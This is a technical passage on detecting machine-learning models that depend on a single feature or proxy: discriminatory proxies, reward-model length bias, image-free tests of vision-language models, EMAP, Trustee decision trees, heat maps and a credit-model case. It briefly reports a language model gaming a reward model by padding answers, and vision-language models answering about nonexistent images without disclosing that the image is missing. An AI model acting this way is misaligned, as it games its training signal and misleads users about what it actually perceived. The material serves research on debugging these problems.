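| Everyone in the white areas | 100% and 0% | White area or not | 1 | 0.5 |
| Everyone in one white and one black area | 50% and 50% | Chosen area or not | 0 | 0.5 |
| In white areas, those who want a loan; in black areas, those who don't | 50% and 50% | White area or not | 1 | 0.5 |

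The rule that chooses one area of each kind uses the postcode, but not the information about race that anyone could infer from it. The rule that also considers interest uses that information to make offers in black areas only to people who are unlikely to accept. Its offers are an XOR of area and interest, so race has no main effect on them, and an audit that compared offer rates would not detect the problem.

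Deleting a protected attribute doesn't prevent a model from using a proxy for it. When Datta and colleagues removed gender from a census dataset and trained a decision tree to predict income, the tree split first on relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife". They add that someone has to judge whether a particular use of a proxy is acceptable. For example, joblessness was associated with gender in a dataset of Japanese credit applications, but a lender might justify considering it.

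Several features that look harmless can also form a strong proxy together. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, measure association by the squared correlation and search over weighted combinations of a model's inputs. Suppose each input has a correlation of 0.3 with the protected attribute, and the rest of its variation is independent noise. Adding up n such inputs cancels much of the noise, and the association of the sum is 0.09n / (0.09n + 0.91):

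| Inputs in the sum | Association with the protected attribute |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.83 |

Yeom and colleagues found this effect in a model that predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 inputs, none of which measured race directly. The strongest association between any single input and the communities' racial make-up was 0.73, while a combination of 58 inputs reached 0.85. The model was a weighted sum, so the effect does not require interactions between inputs. A developer who checks each input separately will underestimate the strength of such a proxy.

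### Length and other single attributes in reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. People choose the longer answer more often than not, so length predicts the label. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), researchers since the earliest work on such training have found scores that rise with length regardless of content. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other surface attributes that can raise a score, including the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the question.

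A correlation between a reward model's scores and answer length could just mean that longer answers are better. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, separated length from quality using school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whichever version of the correct answer it is given.

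All five reward models in the study failed this test, but not all in the same way. The oldest, based on a network called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually preferred the wordy correct answer to the wrong one, so its choices on these problems followed length rather than correctness. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, penalised length instead and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. One of these models led a major reward-model benchmark at the time.

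The models were also biased against hedged answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five favoured a wrong answer stated directly over the same wrong answer with a hedge. The newer models did use correctness, however, so these results show biases towards single attributes rather than complete dependence on one.

Length is best understood as a proxy for completeness. Adding a missing step improves an answer and makes it longer, but padding a correct answer only makes it longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study in which two methods of weakening the link between reward models' scores and length also made the models worse at predicting people's preferences. On prompts where people wanted the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. As with asthma, the proxy becomes less reliable once someone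 acts on it, because a language model trained on the scores can learn to write more without adding anything useful.

### A legitimate dominant cause

Suppose a model predicts whether a batch of vaccine has spoiled, and depends almost entirely on the highest temperature in the refrigerator. The model should depend on this feature, because the temperature is available at prediction time and heat damages the vaccine directly, so the link to spoilage holds at every clinic that stores the vaccine. The model will still fail if the thermometer breaks, so Hall's concerns about drift and manipulation apply even when the feature is a legitimate cause.

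A diagnostic model can reasonably rely on a feature even if changing that feature would not change the outcome. COVID-19 can cause cloudy patches in the lungs, which radiologists look for. Editing the patches out of an X-ray would not cure the patient, but a classifier should still use them because, unlike the lettering, they are produced by the disease at any hospital. A more useful test for a symptom is whether it would change if the disease did.

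A legitimate cause of an outcome can also be associated with a protected attribute. Yeom and colleagues let the developer exempt one such variable. The exemption covers a proxy only if the proxy disappears without that variable and its association with the protected attribute is not much stronger than the variable's own. They tested this on a model that approximated a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. With gang membership exempt, the strongest remaining proxy for race had an association below 0.033, compared with more than 0.06 before. The exemption rests on evidence from outside the model that gang membership contributes to violence, because the model's weights can't show whether it does.

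### Why importance scores cannot tell the explanations apart

Suppose a feature A matches the label in 95% of the training rows, both labels are equally common, and the trained model simply outputs A. Shuffling A lowers the accuracy from 95% to 50%, whatever A is:

| What A is | Permutation importance | Accuracy in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A note that staff add after the outcome, replaced by random values in use | 45 points | 50% |
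| A scanner's mark, unrelated to the label at the new site | 45 points | 50% |
| A proxy for prompt treatment | 45 points | 95% until the hospital changes whom it treats first |
| A cause of the outcome that works the same way everywhere | 45 points | 95% |

The Shapley values are also the same in all four cases, because both measures use only the model and the data table, which are identical. The cases differ in when staff recorded A, how A came to be related to the label, and what will happen later.

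Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, demonstrate the problem with simulated data on whether customers renew a subscription. Because they wrote the simulation, they knew the true effect of every feature. They trained a model on eight features and ranked them by SHAP values. These were the top three, along with the state of the economy:

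| Feature | Effect on predicted renewal | True effect on renewal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discount | Negative | Slightly positive |
| Advertising spending | Positive | None |
| Bugs the customer reported | Positive | None |
| State of the economy | Positive | Positive |

Customers who need the product use it more, report more bugs and renew more often, while the sales staff offer the largest discounts to customers who seem least interested. Advertising spending depends on how much the customer uses the product and how recently the company upgraded it, both of which affect renewal. The model estimates the economy's effect correctly because, in the simulation, the economy is independent of everything else that affects renewal.

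The misleading features do no harm if the company only wants to forecast its revenue and customers and staff keep behaving the same way, but they would if the company spent more on advertising to increase renewals. Dillon and colleagues showed that adjusting for usage and upgrades removes the apparent effect of advertising. The same adjustment can't correct the effect of discounts, because the table has no column for how much a customer needs the product.

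## Detecting single-feature dependence during debugging

A developer has to notice that a feature dominates before working out whether it is a leak, a proxy or a real cause. Importance scores and residual analysis, which looks at where a model's errors fall, can give a first hint. Four other tests give more direct evidence. A developer can run them in the order below, starting with one that needs only the data.

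### Training on part of the input

In the first test, the developer trains a new model on only the suspected feature or one part of the input. They then compare its accuracy with the full model's and with the accuracy of always predicting the most common label.

The classic example comes from language inference. Whether a premise entails a hypothesis depends on both sentences, so a classifier that receives only the hypothesis should do no better than always giving the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, removed the premise from a standard neural classifier and retrained it on ten datasets. It beat the most common label on six of them. These are five of the ten:

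| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Most common label | Hypothesis only | Best full model in 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | Crowdworkers | 34.3% | 69.0% | 89.3% |
| MNLI | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 55.5% | 80.6% |
| SPR | Templates | 65.4% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |
| DPR | Premises with the pronoun filled in | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.5% |

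On SNLI, the best model that used both sentences scored 55 points higher than always predicting the most common label, and a classifier given only the hypothesis scored 35 points higher. On SPR, the hypothesis-only classifier beat the best published result for models that used both sentences.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) traces the SNLI result to the habits of crowdworkers. In one example, a worker was given a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men. The worker wrote an entailed sentence by replacing the woman and the men with "at least three people", a neutral sentence by adding a purpose (to provide for her family), and a contradiction by adding "not". A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs can pick up such habits.

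A high score for the partial model shows that the shortcut is available, but not that the full model uses it, because the two are different models. A low score is weak evidence of safety. On DPR, the best full model also did no better than chance, so the hypothesis-only result may just mean that the classifiers of 2018 were too weak for the task. The test also misses shortcuts that need two features at once, like the light and the camera in the mole photographs.

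### Visual questions without the image

For a model that answers questions about images, a developer can leave out the image as a similar test that needs no retraining. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 this way on six benchmarks. The models usually described a nonexistent image and based their answers on it, without mentioning that the image was missing. On average, they kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy.

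That ratio includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no benchmark, a model with 70% accuracy would keep 71% of it by tossing a coin. For GPT-5.1, the paper gives enough detail on three multiple-choice benchmarks to subtract the score for random guessing:

| Benchmark | Random guessing | No image | With image | Share kept | Share kept above guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
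| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |

So the text alone was enough to produce about half of the apparent visual skill on these benchmarks. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess, so a developer who uses such a prompt will underestimate how much the model can answer from the text alone.

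Asadi and colleagues also trained a partial-input model in the older sense, by fine-tuning a small text-only language model (3 billion parameters) on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This result discredits the benchmark as a measure of vision, but gives little evidence about how the other models reached their answers.

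How much the text gives away depends heavily on the questions:

- Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, put 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks to five models without the images, eight times each. They discarded the questions that the models got right more than half the time on average (80% for yes-or-no questions), which removed 40.7% of the total.
- In *HumanVQA* (2026), accuracy on 960 questions was 49–60% without the image and 57–94% with it, depending on the model.
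- Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, found almost no accuracy without the image. Six open models scored 40–69% on existing benchmark questions with the image and 5–9% without it. Over a third of the images came from text-reading and chart tasks, where the answer is usually in the picture and hard to guess.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) connects these differences to training. Take the best model that uses the image and the best one that ignores it. The gap between their training losses is

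L(ignores image) − L(uses image) = β(D)

where β(D) is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known, averaged over the dataset D. If β(D) is small, training barely penalises a model for ignoring the image. Across the paper's ten subject areas, the image added between 1 and 77 percentage points of accuracy, so the same training method could produce a model that looks at the image in one area and hardly needs it in another.

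A model's accuracy without the image doesn't show what it does when it has the image. Asadi and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the models never use images. To find out whether a model does, a developer needs questions for which the text and the image support different answers.

### Examples where the feature and the label disagree

Suppose the suspected feature matches the label in 950 of 1,000 test examples. Two models with the same overall accuracy can behave very differently on the other 50:

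| Model | Feature matches the label | Feature conflicts with it | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the feature | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Ignores the feature | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Fifty conflicting examples are plenty to tell these two apart, though not to detect a mild dependence. Researchers in language inference collect conflicting examples by taking the ones that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. *HypoNLI* (2020) uses the gap between a model's accuracy on "easy" and "hard" examples to measure how far the model has avoided the hypothesis-only bias.

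Asadi and colleagues' remedy for flawed benchmarks, B-Clean, amounts to the same test. It deletes every question that any of three models answered correctly without the image, which removed about three quarters of each benchmark. Not all of those questions were flawed, since if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions by luck. But on the questions that remain, any of these models that repeats its image-free answer is wrong. GPT-5.1 still scored 67.1% on what was left of MMMU-Pro, so it clearly used the images there. On what was left of MicroVQA it scored 15.4%, which is below random guessing and suggests that it often stuck with the answer it would give from the text alone. Filtering also leaves a higher share of questions that are very hard or have a wrong answer key, so part of the drop may have nothing to do with ignoring images.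 Without images, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the two full benchmarks differed by only four points.

If the data contain too few conflicts, the developer can create them. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had it. In another, half of each did, and in a third there was no watermark. They trained networks on each version and tested them on all three. The scores are the chance that a random dog gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat:

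| Training data | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested with no watermark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

A network that used only the watermark would score 0.80 in the first column and 0.50 in the second, so the network in the top row uses the watermark but also relies on other features. Its score falls further when the watermark is uninformative than when it is absent. Removing the watermark from every picture probably lowers all the "dog" scores by similar amounts, so their order changes less. Deleting a suspicious feature from every example can therefore hide much of a model's dependence on it.

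A more controlled version edits only the suspected feature. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, do this to calculate a "spurious score". They add the feature to images that lack it and that the model doesn't assign to the class associated with it, then measure how often the model switches to that class. They treat a model as dependent on the feature if this happens more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happens less than 10% of the time for every feature they planted.

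A conflict test is close to a test of whether a feature is enough to determine the prediction. It doesn't show that the feature is necessary, since a model that labels any X-ray with a certain hospital tag "child" may also recognise children's bones when there is no tag. A more basic limitation is that the developer must already suspect the right feature.

### Replacing the model with its closest additive version

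The third test needs no suspect feature, only a division of the inputs into two groups. It measures how much of a model's accuracy comes from interactions between the groups. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, designed it for models that classify pairs of texts and images, and called it EMAP, for empirical multimodally-additive projection. For N test pairs, it works like this:

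1. Run the model on every text combined with every image, which gives N² scores.
2. For each text, average the scores over all the images. For each image, average them over all the texts.
3. Give pair i a new score, the sum of its two averages minus the overall average μ:

f̂(tᵢ, vᵢ) = (1/N) Σⱼ f(tᵢ, vⱼ) + (1/N) Σⱼ f(tⱼ, vᵢ) − μ

This is the functional ANOVA decomposition with the whole text as one feature, the whole image as the other, and the interaction term left out. Hessel and Lee proved that no other additive score has a lower squared error against the model's own scores over all N² combinations. The developer then compares the accuracy of the new scores with that of the original ones. Unlike the H-statistic, which measures the size of an interaction, EMAP measures whether the interaction improves accuracy.

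They first checked that the method finds interactions that must be there. In artificial data whose label depended on a product of "text" and "image" features, a neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to chance. They then tried two question-answering datasets whose builders had balanced them so that neither the question nor the image suffices, and seven tasks based on social media posts, which nobody had balanced. The table gives both balanced datasets and four of the seven tasks:

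| Task | Measure | Linear model | Best interactive model | Its additive version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about images (VQA 2.0) | Accuracy | not given | 70.3 | 40.5 |
| Questions about images (GQA) | Accuracy | not given | 60.3 | 41.0 |
| Sentiment of tweets | Accuracy | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |
| Popularity of Reddit posts | Accuracy | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Intent of Instagram posts | AUC | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
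| Role of the image in tweets | F1 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |

Only the last of the seven tasks showed a noticeable loss. On the other six, the additive version did practically as well as the original, and the two chose the same label more than 95% of the time. Retraining the same model with a different random seed gives similar agreement (96%).

Comparing two models isn't enough to show that a gain comes from interactions between text and image. On the tweets, the interactive model beat the linear one by 4.8 points, but removing those interactions with EMAP lowered its score by only 0.2 points. The rest of the gain must have come from better use of the text or the image separately, because EMAP leaves interactions within the text and within the image intact.

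A result of "no loss" doesn't mean that a model contains no interactions. Suppose the text and the image each supply one yes-or-no fact, equally often yes and no, and the answer is "yes" if the score exceeds 0.5:

| Text, image | AND model | Additive version | XOR model | Additive version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no, no | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| no, yes | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| yes, no | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
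| yes, yes | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

The additive version of AND makes the same decisions as the original, but the additive version of XOR can't tell any of the inputs apart. Hessel and Lee note that additive scores can reproduce 14 of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two such facts, all except XOR and its negation. With three facts in the text and three in the image, they sampled more than five million functions and found none that an additive score fits perfectly.

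A model can show "no loss" and still use both parts of the input, because an additive score can combine them. To check whether the model depends on only one part, the developer needs to run the first test again. On the Instagram task, a linear model that used only the text scored 89.9, so the image added little. On the tweet sentiment task, the text alone scored 73.1. The image alone scored 67.2, barely above the 66.2 for always giving the most common answer.

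Hessel and Lee allow that the tasks may need interactions that went unlearned, either because the models had too little data or because they processed the text and images too crudely for useful combinations to emerge. A more recent medical study, *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026), found the same pattern with a different measure. It attributes only 3–5% of the behaviour of four brain-cancer models to interactions between types of data. The model that was worst at ranking patients by survival had the highest share (4.8%), and one of the two best had the lowest (3.0%). Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the better ones evidently didn't get their advantage from more interaction.

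EMAP needs much more computation as N grows. Even a sample of 500 pairs, the size Hessel and Lee suggest for large datasets, takes 250,000 runs. Most of those runs combine a text with an image that never accompanied it, so the averages can include unreliable scores.

### Imitating the model with a small decision tree

The fourth test can suggest which features to suspect. The developer trains a small decision tree to reproduce the model's outputs, and reads off the features it uses. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a program for this called Trustee:

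1. Label the training inputs with the model's own answers instead of the correct ones.
2. Train a tree on a random sample, add the inputs on which it disagrees with the model to the data, and repeat about 50 times.
3. Keep the tree that matches the model best, and cut it down to the few branches that handle the most inputs.
4. Do all of this about ten times, and keep the tree that agrees most with the others.

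They applied it to a published neural network that distinguished traffic in a virtual private network (VPN) from other traffic almost perfectly, using the first 784 bytes of each recording. A tree using only three of those bytes reproduced all of the network's decisions on the test data. The recordings of ordinary traffic all began with a header that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, so the same byte position held different kinds of information in the two classes. Byte 49, for example, was a protocol code of 6 or 17 in most VPN recordings and part of a device's hardware address in the others. The tree first checked whether this byte was 17 or less.

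It would be natural to conclude that the network depended on those three bytes. Jacobs and colleagues tested this by changing them in the VPN recordings to imitate ordinary traffic, which should have reversed the decisions:

| Bytes changed | Network's F1 score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes had no effect on the network's predictions. The missing header shifts everything after it, so dozens of bytes differ between the classes, and the network could still use the others. The tree had found a real shortcut but only some of the features behind it. Like the five temperature sensors, the bytes have to be changed together to reveal the dependence. A tree can match a model on every test input and still use different features, as long as those features vary together in the data.

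Jacobs and colleagues found the same problem in a random forest trained to recognise 13 kinds of network attack, including Heartbleed, which tricks a server into sending back the contents of its memory. The decision tree used to explain the forest identified Heartbleed by the size of the server's largest reply. When they removed that feature, the time between replies separated the attacks almost as well, because the attacker in the training data had never closed the connection. They then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with equally large replies but closed each connection promptly. The forest missed all of them, so large replies alone were not enough for it to detect Heartbleed, although reply size came first in the tree.

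Removing features one by one and retraining also doesn't establish whether a model depends on a single feature. A third model used 4,480 bits from each traffic sample, and its tree relied on a counter called time-to-live (TTL), which happened to identify the machine that sent the traffic. The researchers deleted this field and other prominent ones until only the bits of a single field remained, and the retrained model still reached an F1 score of 0.990.

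Collecting new data helped more. A follow-up paper, *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023), used Trustee in a loop with data collection. The trees for four models all began with the TTL shortcut. After a round of data collection, they all began with another suspicious feature, the initial window size in the replies. After a further round, no obvious shortcut remained, though subtler ones could, according to the paper.

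A small tree is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a fault. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the problem may be simple and not need machine learning. Only someone who knows what byte 49 contains can tell which is the case.

### Whether explanations reveal an unsuspected shortcut

Many developers would begin with an explanation method instead, such as a heat map of the pixels that influenced a decision. These methods have had well-known successes, including a heat map that showed a model was relying on a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether they work for someone who doesn't know what to look for.

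They planted three artificial signals in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs: a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. This gave them models that demonstrably depended on a signal, by the spurious score, and normal models that did not. They then compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity, on which 0.2–0.4 counts as weak, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

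| Heat maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependent model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dependent model against normal model, on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

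The first row shows that the maps highlight the tag when the model uses it. The values in the second row are nearly as high, so the maps also highlight the tag when the model ignores it. The third row represents a developer who happens to inspect only images without the tag. For Guided Backprop, the two models' maps look much alike. For the other methods they differ, but the developer has no normal model to compare with and couldn't tell what the difference means. None of the methods reliably detected the blur, even when the researchers tested for it.

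In a second experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and not the other. The median ratings run from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

| What participants received | Normal model, no warning | Dependent model, no warning | Dependent model, warning |
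| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made participants slightly less willing to recommend the faulty model, but no median rating fell below neutral among those who had not been warned. Only participants who received both a warning and concept scores rejected the model. Concept scores measure a model's sensitivity to a concept the user chooses, so they can reveal reliance on the tag only if someone has already thought to test for it.

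The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues suggests that heat maps mislead because they highlight a watermark whether or not it was useful in training. They applied five attribution methods to their cat-and-dog networks and measured the average importance of pixels in the watermarked area relative to the whole image. This ratio was about 2 when the test image had a watermark and about 1 when it didn't, both for networks trained with a useful or useless watermark and for networks trained without one. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45–67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2–3%.

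Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them about equally well. Yet with two of the methods, Gradient SHAP and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it. These maps were evidently responding to how large the pixel values were. Heat maps could be defended as measuring influence on the output rather than information about the label, and even the networks trained without watermarks scored somewhat worse on images that had them. But that defence does not easily explain why inverting the colours reversed the watermark's effect on the maps.

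The experiments tested particular attribution methods on image networks, so they don't show that Shapley values are unreliable for a table with 20 columns. But they do show that a bright patch on a heat map only suggests what the model relies on, and the developer should check by editing the patch. The netUnicorn study reached a similar conclusion about LIME and SHAP, two explanation methods, on network traffic. Their results agreed with the trees but were not enough to establish that the models had learned the TTL shortcut.

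### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Since people miss shortcuts that they don't suspect, researchers have tried to automate the search. An early method, SpRAy, grouped similar heat maps from across a dataset so that a person could inspect a few typical ones. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, add a comparison between three models:

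- the model under suspicion;
- a model that predicts a sensitive attribute, such as the patient's sex;
- a reference model for the original task, which they train on data balanced for that attribute.

They divide each image into a grid and rank the squares by importance for each model. If the suspect model and the attribute model favour the same squares, beyond what the reference model explains, those squares probably contain a shortcut. In symbols, with u, v and w for the rankings of the suspect, attribute and reference models, the shortcut score of an image is the partial correlation

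ρ = corr(u after removing w, v after removing w)

Each square's contribution to this correlation is plotted on a map of the image, and a matching map shows the legitimate evidence. A clustering program then groups images with similar maps. The researchers studied five datasets, including chest X-rays, skin lesions and birds, and found that one dataset could contain several distinct patterns, which a single average map would have blurred together. The groups also had different error rates, so an auditor can start with the group that has the highest. To check that the maps reflected what the models used, the researchers masked the squares marked as legitimate evidence, and performance dropped substantially.

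The comparison may partly avoid the problem that Clark and colleagues found. All three models process the same image, so a bright watermark should raise the importance of its squares in all three rankings, and subtracting the reference model removes much of that shared effect. But the method locates a shortcut only for an attribute that someone has named and labelled. Other methods look for groups of images with high error rates and don't need such a label, but they don't identify which feature is responsible.

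For text, a developer can use the search for interacting words that Kang and colleagues applied to the altered trolley problem, without suspecting a particular word beforehand. But the search explains one answer at a time, so the developer has to notice the wrong answer first.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) also tests whether a vision-language model's internal activity reveals that it is answering from the text alone. The researchers run the model on each question with and without the image, then compare the two responses to label the one given with the image as grounded or "mirage-like". They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict this label from the model's internal activity. A working probe could flag suspect answers in deployment, where running every question twice would be too slow.

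The labels are only a proxy for whether the model used the image. If someone asks for the colour of a banana in a photograph, a model may answer "yellow" with and without the image, even if it used the image when it had one. A probe trained on such labels could learn to recognise questions that are easy to guess instead of cases where the model ignored the image. A photograph of a banana painted blue would help distinguish the two, because a model that uses the image should answer "blue".

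## A worked case: a credit model and one payment variable

The credit model that Hall debugged in 2019 is a good case for these tests because the notebook gives the data, code and intermediate results. Hall concluded that the model depended too much on a single input. The model does rely heavily on that input, but much of the evidence for excessive reliance would look the same if the model had weighted the input correctly.

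### The data and the model

The data describe 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan in 2005, 22% of whom defaulted the following month. The 23 inputs are the credit limit, four demographic columns, and six months each of repayment statuses, bills and payments. PAY_0 is the repayment status for September, the latest month. It is −2 for customers who did not use the card, −1 for those who paid on time, 0 for those who carried a balance, and otherwise the number of months they were behind. Its correlation with default is 0.32, the highest of any input, followed by August's status at 0.26.

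Hall trained an XGBoost model on 20,946 customers and tested it on the other 9,054. A constraint prevented the predicted risk from falling as PAY_0 rose. The model flags a customer as a likely defaulter if the predicted probability of default exceeds 0.25, the cutoff that gave the best balance of precision and recall on the test data. It flagged 2,399 test customers, of whom 1,207 defaulted, and missed another 779 defaulters. Its accuracy was 78%, the same as predicting that nobody defaults, because the low cutoff catches more defaulters but also produces many false alarms.

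### Errors at each repayment level

A residual measures how wrong a model was about one case. Hall used the log loss, which is −ln(p) for a customer who defaulted and −ln(1 − p) for one who didn't, where p is the predicted probability of default. The largest residual, 4.83, belonged to a customer with a high credit limit and no late payments, who defaulted despite a predicted risk of 0.8%. Hall and Burt note that residuals require the true outcomes, which makes them hard to use for monitoring a model in real time.

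Two groups had large residuals: customers at level 1 or below who defaulted, and customers at level 2 or above who paid. Hall then broke the errors down by level:

| PAY_0 | Customers who defaulted | Defaulters flagged | Payers flagged | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 12.4% | 11.9% | 3.9% | 85.7% |
| −1 | 16.8% | 26.7% | 8.7% | 80.5% |
| 0 | 12.1% | 14.3% | 3.7% | 86.4% |
| 1 | 32.5% | 93.0% | 77.1% | 45.7% |
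| 2 | 70.9% | 100% | 100% | 70.9% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 100% | 100% | 74.8% |
| 4 | 57.1% | 100% | 100% | 57.1% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 100% | 100% | 44.4% |
| 6 | 25.0% | 100% | 100% | 25.0% |
| 7 | 50.0% | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 75.0% | 100% | 100% | 75.0% |

The model flags every test customer who is two or more months behind, including the 29% at level 2 who went on to pay. At level 0, it misses six out of seven defaulters. Hall attributed the contrast to a shortage of data above level 1 and warned that the mistakes could become more costly in a recession, when more customers with good records might suddenly default.

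The rows for level 4 and above are weak evidence because each probably contains only a handful of customers. Default rates such as 25.0% and 44.4% are consistent with one default among four customers and four among nine.

### The linear benchmark

A benchmark is a simpler, trusted model that a developer compares with a complex one. Hall's benchmark was a penalised logistic regression, a linear model whose training discourages large weights. Its average log loss on the test customers was 0.461, against 0.426 for the boosted trees. Predicting the overall default rate for every customer would give 0.526, so the linear model achieves about two thirds of the boosted trees' improvement over that baseline.

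Hall also found 502 customers on whom the linear model was right and the boosted model wrong, and suggested looking for what they had in common. This group doesn't fit the diagnosis well, because at least half of them had a PAY_0 of 0 or below and so weren't late in September. One customer had paid on time in September but had been three months behind in August. The boosted model put this customer's risk of default at 52%, and the linear model put it at 23%.

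The two models also had different cutoffs, 0.25 for the boosted model and 0.30 for the other. About 98% of the 502 customers did not default, so the boosted model's errors on them were mostly false alarms, usually by a narrow margin. Its median prediction for the group was 0.298, so about half of the disagreements would disappear if both models used a cutoff of 0.30. Hall doesn't say how many customers only the boosted model got right, so the 502 cases don't show which model makes better decisions.

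The linear model also has the alleged fault of relying heavily on PAY_0. In a separate comparison on the same data, Hall (2020) trained a similar linear model without the demographic columns. In that model, each extra level of PAY_0 added 0.54 to the log-odds of default, six times as much as each extra level of August's repayment status.

### A jump, with little sign of interaction

In the companion notebook, Hall (2019) measured the partial dependence on PAY_0, by setting everyone's status to the same level and averaging the predictions. (The model there had the same settings but more trees.)

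| Everyone's PAY_0 set to | Average predicted risk |
| --- | --- |
| −2 | 16.5% |
| −1 | 17.5% |
| 0 | 17.6% |
| 1 | 26.1% |
| 2 | 55.7% |
| 3 to 10 | 55.7% |

The effect is strongly non-linear, since nearly all of it comes from the steps up to levels 1 and 2. Hall also drew the curve for individual customers. These curves did not diverge from the average, which Hall took as a sign that PAY_0 had no strong interactions in the observed data.

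In a later teaching notebook, Hall (2020) treated each repayment status as a separate category, so that the linear model could give every level its own weight. The linear model's log loss was then 0.440, against 0.432 for boosted trees. The gap had shrunk from 0.035 to less than 0.01, although the notebook also used a different data split and different training settings. Like the earlier evidence, this suggests that much of the boosted model's original advantage may have come from fitting the jump at level 2, which requires only a non-linear main effect.

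Hall did find interactions by trying 10,000 combinations of PAY_0, July's status and the two latest payments on one customer. Some were between a high PAY_0 and very large payments, including payments above the customer's credit limit. Such customers are unlikely to exist, and Hall recommended removing these interactions from the model.

### Is it a mistake to flag every late payer?

With a cutoff of 0.25, the model should flag a customer whose risk is 70.9%. Flagging everyone at level 2 is wrong only if the other columns can identify a group at that level whose risk is below 25%. The error table doesn't show whether such a group exists.

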